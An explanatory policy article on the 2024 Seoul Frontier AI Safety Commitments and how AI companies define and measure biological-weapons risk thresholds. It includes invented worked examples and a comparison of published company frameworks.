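# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and Company Thresholds for Biological Risk

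## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Sixteen technology companies made them to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined in February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Each framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. Ministers in Seoul counted help with biological and chemical weapons among the severe risks, but each company could choose which risks its framework covered.

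### The summit, the signatories and the deadline

Britain held the first meeting in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and co-chaired the Seoul meeting with South Korea six months later. The UK government's press release for the opening day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen signatories. Nine were based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with its AI laboratory Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

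On 7 February 2025 the UK government added four companies to the list (MLex, 2025). They were the chip designer NVIDIA; Magic, a Californian start-up that works on automating research and code; and two Chinese developers of language models, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The companies promised their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", and the commitments gave no calendar date. The press release placed the summit in early 2025, and it opened in Paris on 10 February. That gave the original sixteen companies just under nine months, and a late joiner without a framework three days.

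### The eight paragraphs

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is short. After the promise to publish comes a list of good practices that the companies affirmed, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model) and the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes: the companies manage risks effectively, they are accountable for doing so, and outsiders can see how they do it. In brief, the companies undertook to:

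- I. assess the risks of their models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of safeguards and of outside evaluations;
- II. set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether models have breached them;
- III. explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds;
- IV. set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold;
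- V. keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and contribute to best practice and international standards;
- VI. adhere to paragraphs I to V, and assign roles, responsibilities and resources for the purpose;
- VII. give the public a view of how they carry out the promises;
- VIII. explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

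An exception in Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. The company should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. The exception matters especially in biology, where a full account of what a model got right in a test could itself be hazardous.

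### Thresholds and the words "unless adequately mitigated"

Under paragraph II, a signatory "will" set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and will assess whether a model has breached them, including how close it is to a breach. The rest of the paragraph uses the weaker "should". Companies should take input on the thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. The thresholds should fit the relevant international agreements to which those governments are party. Companies should also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give "specific examples of situations" in which a model would pose intolerable risk. A closing note adds, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

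The same note lets companies base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or some mixture. The two types that matter most here are risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which companies would usually state as a likelihood and a severity, much as aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A capability threshold marks something that a model can do, or can help someone do, before safeguards are considered. Most frameworks use capability thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a practical reason: AI has no long accident record from which to estimate probabilities, but a developer can test what a model is able to do. However, capability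 is only an indirect proxy for risk, since it leaves out how people will use the system.

A biological threshold is the point at which a model's biological capabilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards", in the words of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Companies often state it in terms of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, the resources the person is assumed to have anyway. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) gave search engines and textbooks as examples of that baseline. It excluded other companies' language models, because otherwise each developer could cite its rivals' dangerous models as a reason to release its own.

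Safeguards are the measures that keep a dangerous capability from being misused or stolen: training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask for, and securing the weights. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" lets a company take these measures into account when judging whether a model's risk is acceptable. Suppose a company sets its threshold at significant help for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, and a new model, tested without safeguards, can give such help. The model has crossed the threshold, but the company may still release it if refusals, monitoring and security reduce the remaining risk enough. The company must halt only if it cannot meet the duties that crossing the threshold triggers.

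Under paragraph IV, signatories will set out in advance the processes they intend to follow when risks meet or exceed a threshold. These include developing and deploying further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risks are those that remain after mitigation. If no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, the company that wants to release the model also assesses the residual risk, and paragraph IV does not require anyone else to confirm the result.

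Paragraph II of the commitments describes a threshold for risk before mitigation, while paragraphs III and IV are about keeping risk below the threshold after mitigation. These do not quite fit together if the threshold is for capability, because a filter on a model's answers lowers the risk but does not change the underlying capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had already dealt with this problem by scoring every model before and after mitigation on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would deploy only models whose score after mitigation was medium or below, and would further develop only those whose score was high or below. The Seoul text has no such scale and does not define "severe" or "intolerable". Anthropic, by contrast, had specified that the catastrophes it had in mind would cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

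### No risk domain in the text

The commitments do not mention biology, chemistry, weapons or cyberattacks. The companies promised to set thresholds for "severe risks" but did not specify which risks those were. A signatory could therefore publish a framework with thresholds for cyberattacks and none for biological risk, and nobody could show from the text that it had broken its promise.

The signatories did not all have the same risks in mind, even when the commitments were announced. In the UK government's press release, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, listed the most pressing concerns as misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. He asked for the risks "most likely to create problems" to be given priority. Cohere later published a framework with a similar focus. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison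 by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code for Cohere, but not biological weapons.

The commitments come closest to addressing biological risk in paragraph II, in the clause on international agreements. Most governments are party to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a company could read the clause as a reason to treat such weapons as intolerable. But the company would have to infer this, and the clause is one of those that use "should".

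### What pointed the companies to biology

The companies' commitments do not mention biological weapons, but governments addressed them a day later. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In paragraph 1.3, they recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The next paragraph covers the other capability they singled out, a model's ability to evade human oversight.

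The ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk together with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. This was much weaker than the commitment the companies had made the day before. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would establish thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". She did not mention the qualification about mitigation in the companies' commitment.

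No company signed the Ministerial Statement, and it placed no duty on companies. But it recorded what home governments regarded as severe, and under paragraph II of the Commitments, companies were to seek those governments' input. Fifteen of the original sixteen signatories had their headquarters in countries whose ministers signed the statement. The exception was Zhipu.ai, because China took part in the discussions but did not sign. MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Commitments later, are also based in China.

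The second influence was the frameworks that three signatories already had. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three covered biology:

- Anthropic's policy, in force from 19 September 2023, had safety levels modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic called the evaluation of bioweapons risks its "first area of effort".
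- OpenAI's framework, dated 18 December 2023, had four tracked categories. One was CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the heading under which many companies place biological risk. The others were cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 1.0, had biosecurity as one of four domains, with one capability level for help to amateurs and another for help to experts. Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks were only candidates for a later version.

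Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments, and planned to discuss it in Seoul, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), gave early 2025 as the target for putting the framework fully into practice, which is also when the Seoul deadline fell.

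A company that started from these models would probably write a biological threshold without being told to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which its member firms drew up after Seoul, also recommended that every framework analyse risks from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and noted that there was no broad consensus on any other domain. By December 2025, companies had published twelve frameworks, and METR counted help with biological weapons among their most common threat models. Convention among developers explains this better than the wording of the promise does.

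### A date, a document and a list of names

The Seoul commitments are a forcing mechanism, an arrangement meant to make companies produce something they would otherwise delay or omit. Each company agreed to publish a framework by a set date, and the governments published the companies' names, so anyone could see which companies had not published one by then.

Such an arrangement relies on reputation to put pressure on companies. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the UK government's press release that he expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". There is some reason to think companies care about such judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly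 when their standing affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

The text assigned no regulator to receive or check the frameworks. It had no template, so each company could decide how long and how exact its framework would be. It also set no penalty for missing the deadline or for producing a poor document. In the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published, the world leaders who met virtually on the summit's first day only "note" the commitments, without adopting them as their own.

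Governments offered the companies help. In November 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) held an invitation-only conference for about a hundred people and asked signatories to send in existing or draft frameworks for discussion. The UK government described the conference as a forum for exchanging ideas on best practice while developers refined their frameworks before the Paris summit.

Supporters of the commitments understood these limits. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the same press release and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the companies had in effect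 promised to write responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and that this was perhaps the best promise available short of agreeing on one specific policy. But the commitments did not settle where the thresholds would lie or whether the mitigations would suffice, which the post called "absolutely crucial", and it warned that "if a company makes a basically meaningless RSP, people might not notice". Readers can easily tell whether a company has missed the deadline to publish a policy, but they need some expertise to tell whether a published policy has any substance.

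### Two ways out

A signatory that wanted to do less could rely on the definition of "frontier AI". The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, and only if their abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Read literally, that covers very few systems at any moment, and the standard rises each time a better model appears. The commitments include no list of models or computing-power threshold, so each company decides whether it has a frontier model. The definition is poorly suited to biological risk, because a model that can help a novice toward a weapon remains just as useful to the novice after a competitor releases a stronger one. It also excludes specialised tools for biological design, since they are not general-purpose.

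A sentence near the top of the text also gives the companies leeway. Because the science is still developing, their approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided that they explain the change, "including their reasons, through public updates". A signatory may therefore loosen or even drop a biological threshold and stay within the commitments, as long as it publicly explains why. The sentence does not apply to the promise to publish a framework, so it does not excuse a company that produced none.

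Some such allowance was hard to avoid because the companies had described all three early frameworks as provisional. None is still in force in its original form. OpenAI replaced its beta with version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released version 3.0 of its framework that September and version 3.1 the following April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

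## How to judge a biological threshold against the promise

Paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments contain seven promises that a reader can check against a published framework. The commitments do not define what counts as keeping these promises, so the standards below are an interpretation. For each promise, a framework can contain something that satisfies it or something weaker that only looks similar.

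| Promise | What would satisfy it | What would only appear to |
|---|---|---|
| State a threshold | A sentence that names the people helped, the kind of help and the harm at which risk becomes intolerable | A list of risks the company takes seriously, or a plan to set a threshold later |
| Make it possible to assess a breach | A measurement and a cut-off that different evaluators would apply in the same way | Words such as "severe" or "significant" with no test attached |
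| Monitor how close a model is | Regular results on the same scale as the threshold, and a warning level below it | Test scores with no indication of how far they are from the threshold |
| Explain the choice | The threat scenario, the evidence and the tolerated level of harm behind the cut-off | A statement that the company consulted experts or followed industry practice |
| Give specific examples | A described situation in which the company would call the risk intolerable | The name of a category, such as "CBRN misuse" |
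| Take input from trusted outsiders | Who commented on the threshold, and what the company changed as a result | Thanks to unnamed experts, or outside testing of a finished model |
| Follow a process after a breach | A named decision-maker, required safeguards and a condition under which the company stops | A sentence saying that the company may consider a pause |

Explanations, examples and outside input fall under the weaker "should", so a framework without them does not break a firm promise.

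A company could keep all seven promises and still set a threshold that most experts would think far too high. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), published four months after the summit, is more demanding than the promises. It proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators and six possible grades.

### Whether anyone can tell that a model has crossed the threshold

The other promises depend on this one, because a company cannot monitor how close it is to a threshold that it cannot locate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable standard, which is that several evaluators with access to the same resources should agree on whether a model has reached the threshold. Many frameworks would fail this standard. Stelling and colleagues found terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable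 quantitative or qualitative conditions attached. Companies also often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

A company may struggle to apply even its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite the system card, a report that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It added that many models already gave "significant help" to people working on novel weapons if the upper threshold was read literally. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risks it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording.

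According to METR, xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more heavily than most other companies do. A benchmark is a standard set of questions with scored answers, so outsiders who have the questions can check the result. But a high score in biology is only indirect evidence that a model would help someone make a weapon, so a numerical cut-off alone is not enough to measure that risk.

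The same gap makes it hard to tell how close a model is to a threshold. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reported many measurements of biological capability but did not translate them into real-world risk, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

A company also needs a rule for uncertain results. Raman and colleagues write that it can compare the threshold with either the average measured uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval, the range of values that the data support. This choice can determine whether a model counts as crossing the threshold. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' scores to 1.97 times the comparison group's, just short of the doubling that the company had set in advance as its signal. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no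 confidence interval. Almost any margin of error would have put the upper end above two.

Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, with the threshold set where the increase in risk is "substantial" but not yet severe. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert, since users can remove the safeguards.

### Reasons, outside advice and what happens next

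An explanation should connect the threshold to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that was. Biological examples need to be written carefully, but a company can describe the person being helped, the kind of help and the result without naming an organism or a method.

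Paragraph II covers outside advice on where the threshold should lie. Outside testing of a model falls under paragraph I, so counting it as advice on the threshold overstates the outside input. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, which goes further than the commitments do.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe what they would do after a breach, even for steps as serious as pausing development. It was also unclear who would make the final decision. These gaps matter because a company with a finished model has strong incentives to conclude that its risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues see those incentives as a main reason to set the limit in advance.

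Companies often use vaguer wording for the paragraph IV decision on residual risk than for the capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's test as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon's as whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A reader therefore has to check whether outsiders could assess both decisions, because a precise capability threshold is of limited use if undefined terms in the residual-risk test let the company release the model anyway.

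### Who gets help, and with what

The thresholds that companies had published by May 2025 mostly differed only slightly, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief on biosafety. They concerned whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Setting such a threshold involves choices about almost every part of that description.

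A threshold may cover help to novices, experts or state programmes. Thresholds usually specify novices because there are so many of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by lone individuals or very small groups. The model includes about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If AI raised the share of doctorate holders who could make a dangerous virus from 20% to 40%, another 30,000 people could make one. If it raised the share of bachelor's graduates from 1% to 11%, another two million could. Nearly all of them would never try, but the few who might would come from a much larger group.

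Experts and state programmes are fewer than novices, but with help they might produce something worse than any known threat, so several companies have a second, higher threshold for experts who develop novel weapons. Righetti estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year in a scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning, and 50,000 when the scenario also includes the discovery of new viruses. But the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled people. A framework that covers only novices and known threats can still satisfy the Seoul text, though it leaves out the most destructive cases.

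A threshold may cover only making a weapon, or using it as well. In May 2025 Anthropic's threshold covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with any one of these was enough. Amazon's threshold was higher. It required that a non-expert be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so the model had to help with both steps and the result had to be dependable. Including deployment also makes a threshold harder to test. Anterola and colleagues found that existing evaluations mostly measure knowledge and planning, and that the later, more physical stages have no accepted test.

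### How much uplift is "significant"

Every threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison qualified uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what the word means, and that this makes thresholds hard to compare between companies.

A statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter, because a large enough trial can detect very small effects. Raman and colleagues warn against calling every detectable increase intolerable, because that would punish companies for measuring carefully. They give the example of a 10% gain in accuracy, which could be detectable but might not be important. However, they define "substantial" only as "something greater than detectable", without specifying how much greater. For CBRN weapons, they recommend setting the threshold at a model being "substantially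 more useful" than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. This threshold specifies a baseline and covers both planning and execution, but evaluators could still disagree about whether a model had crossed it. They offer it as a template, to which a company would add its own risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

A ratio, such as a doubling, is more precise, but it does not show how much harm is at stake. Koessler and colleagues argue that increases in risk should be stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In biology, tripling the chance of success could be disastrous or trivial, depending on what the chance was before.

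It is hard to quantify uplift and to set a credible baseline. Experts who contributed to a report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to uncertain biological data and to tacit knowledge, the laboratory skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A model's uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. Companies have compared their models with the tools of a fixed year, with what is publicly available today, and with competitors' models. In mid-2025, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, OpenAI used the tools of 2021, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft used current tools. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of company policies, found that developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they meant.

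The main argument for measuring uplift against a fixed year is that it keeps the standard from shifting. If public tools improve as fast as new models, measured uplift over current tools may stay flat or fall while the models become more dangerous in absolute terms. The Frontier Model Forum calls one version of this problem "risk creep", in which each new model adds a small amount of risk and the total grows, though no single model crosses a threshold.

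The argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a new model may do little good if anyone can already download one that gives the same help. A fixed baseline could then put a careful company at a disadvantage without making the public much safer. It also becomes outdated for reasons unrelated to AI, such as changes in the threats themselves. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers it sensible in general to measure the risk that a model adds to some baseline. But it also says that some companies have recently gone further and may now lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

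That step has the weakest justification. One irresponsible release would change the baseline for everybody, and Koessler and colleagues describe how each company could act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also matters whether a competitor's model will remain available. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. Raman and colleagues therefore object especially to developers of open-weight models comparing each release with their previous one, a practice they call "a slippery slope". OpenAI's April 2025 framework limits the danger by requiring the company to confirm that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

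The Seoul text specifies no baseline, so a company can keep its promise whether it compares a model with the tools of a fixed year or with current ones. But it has to say which baseline it uses, or outsiders cannot assess a breach. It can also use both, applying the fixed year when it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and considering current tools only when it decides which safeguards are worthwhile. Anthropic did roughly this under its 2025 policy, which measured capability against a 2023 baseline and allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards if another developer passed the threshold without equivalent protection.

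### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief compares capability, outcome-based, risk and compute thresholds.

A model's capabilities are easier to test than the risk it poses, but capability thresholds leave out how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get access to the model and how well society is prepared. A company that ignores these factors may set its thresholds too strictly or too loosely. It may also set thresholds in different fields at very different levels of risk, and so spend heavily on a smaller danger while neglecting a larger one.

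A company that sets an outcome-based threshold starts with the harm it wants to prevent. It describes threat scenarios, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and tests how much the model would contribute to them. Meta took this approach in its February 2025 framework. The scenarios can stay the same as models change, and the company does not have to treat all biological knowledge as dangerous when much of it is useful in medicine. But realistic scenarios are hard to write and even harder to test, and a danger the company did not foresee will not trigger the threshold.

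Risk thresholds address the harm itself. A company can state them in the same unit for biology and cyberattacks, such as expected deaths, and can then choose the cheapest safeguards that keep the risk below the limit. But somebody has to estimate the risk, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could each judge one stage of an attack, so that nobody could easily steer the overall estimate. Somebody also has to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable, though Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a model.

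The estimates are especially poor in biology. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. They could use incident data for cyberattacks, but in biology the number of sophisticated attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the probability of success for a whole attack, and the casualties are hypothetical. They concluded they could not yet set a numerical minimum.

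Compute thresholds limit the computing power used in training. A company knows this figure early, often before training begins, and it is easy to check. But developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit may miss a small dangerous model while catching many large harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum would use such limits only as a first filter. They also fit the Seoul promise badly, because a company with only a compute threshold has said which models it will examine but not when their risk would be intolerable.

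Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it can accept, then work out which capability would take it past that level, and rely mainly on that capability threshold for its decisions. This gives the company a threshold it can test and a reason for setting it where it does.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year at a biological attack, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 a year. A new model, tested without safeguards, raises the chance of success to 0.3%. Expected deaths rise to 300 a year, so the model has tripled the risk and added 200 expected deaths a year.

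Now suppose that public tools have improved in the meantime, and that a novice without the new model has a 0.25% chance. Expected deaths are already 250. The new model still brings the total to 300, but its uplift is now 1.2 times and it adds only 50 deaths. The verdict depends on the baseline and on the kind of threshold:

| Kind of threshold | Invented wording | Against the original tools (0.1%) | Against today's tools (0.25%) |
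|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model at least doubles a novice's chance of success | Crossed: 3 times | Not crossed: 1.2 times |
| Outcome-based | The model lets a novice carry out a mass-casualty attack that would otherwise be impossible | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Risk | The model adds more than 100 expected deaths a year | Crossed: 200 | Not crossed: 50 |
| Compute | Training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Depends only on training | Depends only on training |

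The outcome-based threshold misses the model because the attack was already possible, if very unlikely. A company could avoid this by grading how much the model contributes to the scenario, but it would then need a baseline and a definition of "significant" again.

Under the moving baseline, the company could release the model without further safeguards, and so could the next company. Six models in a row could each raise the chance of success by a factor of 1.2 without crossing the threshold, and together they would almost triple that chance.

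A limit on total risk would avoid the baseline problem, but it is usually less practical than a limit on the increase. If the limit were 200 expected deaths a year, today's public tools would already have exceeded it, and the company would have to hold back even a model that added no risk. Limits from other industries would be stricter still. Among those that Koessler and colleagues list, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. In the example, the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 is about 1% a year before the new model exists.

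The example also shows how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. If it accepts at most 100 additional deaths a year, the chance of success may rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the capability threshold is a doubling of that chance. If the original chance had been 0.001%, even a tripling would have added only two expected deaths a year, so a threshold of a doubling would have been far too strict.

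The next step is to account for safeguards. Suppose refusals and monitoring remove three quarters of the increase, lowering the chance of success to 0.15%. The model then adds 50 expected deaths a year, so under paragraph IV the company may release it.

Real estimates are much less certain. Righetti considered AI systems that enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of a given complexity and also help plan an attack. Without safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 figure was 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000. With a range this wide, a company could find a defensible estimate on either side of almost any limit. The calculation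 can help explain a threshold and expose its assumptions, but it is too uncertain to be the only test of whether a model has crossed one.

### A vague threshold rewritten

Another invented text reads, "We will not deploy models that provide significant uplift to actors seeking to develop biological weapons, unless appropriate mitigations are in place." This is a threshold of a kind, but it does not specify the actors, the baseline or the amount of uplift, so nobody could show that the company had breached it. It also gives no reasons or examples and describes no outside advice or procedure.

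The version below uses the numbers from the worked example. It defines a severe attack as one that kills more than 1,000 people, which is one of the criteria for a catastrophic event in the UK's National Risk Register. It covers only help with making a weapon, because no accepted test exists for help with deploying one. This is also more cautious, since a model can cross the threshold without helping anyone use the weapon. A company that uses this version has to publish the number of expected deaths it would accept, which may be one reason companies rarely explain their thresholds this way.

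> We consider the risk from a model intolerable, unless we reduce it, if the model at least doubles the chance that people with a science degree but no specialist training can make a known biological weapon capable of killing more than 1,000 people. We compare them with similar people who have only the online tools of 2023. The risk would be intolerable if, for example, science graduates who had failed with search engines and textbooks regularly succeeded once the model had diagnosed their mistakes. We chose a doubling because we estimate that it would add 100 expected deaths a year, the most we will accept. We publish the assumptions behind this estimate and its range of uncertainty. We test for this uplift in a controlled trial with harmless substitute tasks and the model's safeguards switched off. The model crosses the threshold if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for uplift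 is 2 or more. We repeat the trial before each major release and at least every six months, and publish the results. At an uplift of 1.5 we begin to prepare stronger safeguards. Our home government's AI institute and two biosecurity organisations, which we name in an annex, reviewed a draft of this threshold. We publish their comments and our replies, and share hazardous details only with the institute. If a model crosses the threshold, our chief safety officer suspends its release the same day. We then repeat the trial with safeguards switched on, and ask participants to try to get around them. The board's safety committee may approve release only if the upper end of the interval is now below 2. If we cannot achieve this, we will not deploy the model or develop it further.

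## The biological thresholds the companies published

By May 2025, no company had published a biological threshold as specific as the invented one above. METR compared twelve frameworks in March 2025 and found capability thresholds in those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Magic and xAI. All nine addressed biological weapons. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had published frameworks without capability thresholds.

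Two companies changed their wording soon after the deadline. Anthropic replaced version 2.0 of its policy with version 2.1 on 31 March 2025, and version 2.2 of 14 May amended only a footnote about security. OpenAI replaced its 2023 beta with version 2 on 15 April. The other seven companies kept the same text throughout: Google DeepMind's version 2.0 (4 February 2025), Meta's version 1.1 (3 February 2025), the February 2025 frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and G42, xAI's February 2025 draft, and Magic's July 2024 policy.

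### Help for novices

Eight of the nine companies, all but xAI, set a threshold for AI that helps people with little training or few resources make a biological weapon. These companies differ on how much help crosses the threshold.

Anthropic calls its threshold for such help CBRN-3. A model crosses it if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic background in science or engineering to obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon. Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

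In the footnotes, Anthropic admits that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It therefore keeps a list of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The Seoul commitments allow this, but the public can read the general threshold without the list that makes it more precise.

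The policy also defines CBRN-3 in two ways. Under the full definition, in an appendix, help with any one stage is enough to meet the threshold, but the summary in the main text refers to people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. Anthropic directs readers to the appendix for the complete definition, so the appendix's broader wording presumably applies.

A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and measures the assistance against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Of the 20 million science and engineering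 graduates in Righetti's model, 0.01% would be 2,000 people.

Anthropic's threshold depends on how much a model helps, so a model can cross it even if most of the people it helps would still fail. OpenAI and several other companies instead describe a novice who succeeds. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has the most demanding version. It requires reliable production and deployment, and the help must be "expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives "material uplift" beyond what is publicly available.

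METR quotes thresholds from G42 and Magic that include no baseline. G42's covers a model that enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, whether by giving detailed advice or by automating parts of the work. Magic's refers to a non-expert who could make "a viable pandemic agent". Magic's threshold for novices is narrower than G42's because it would exclude a weapon that could kill thousands of people without spreading from person to person.

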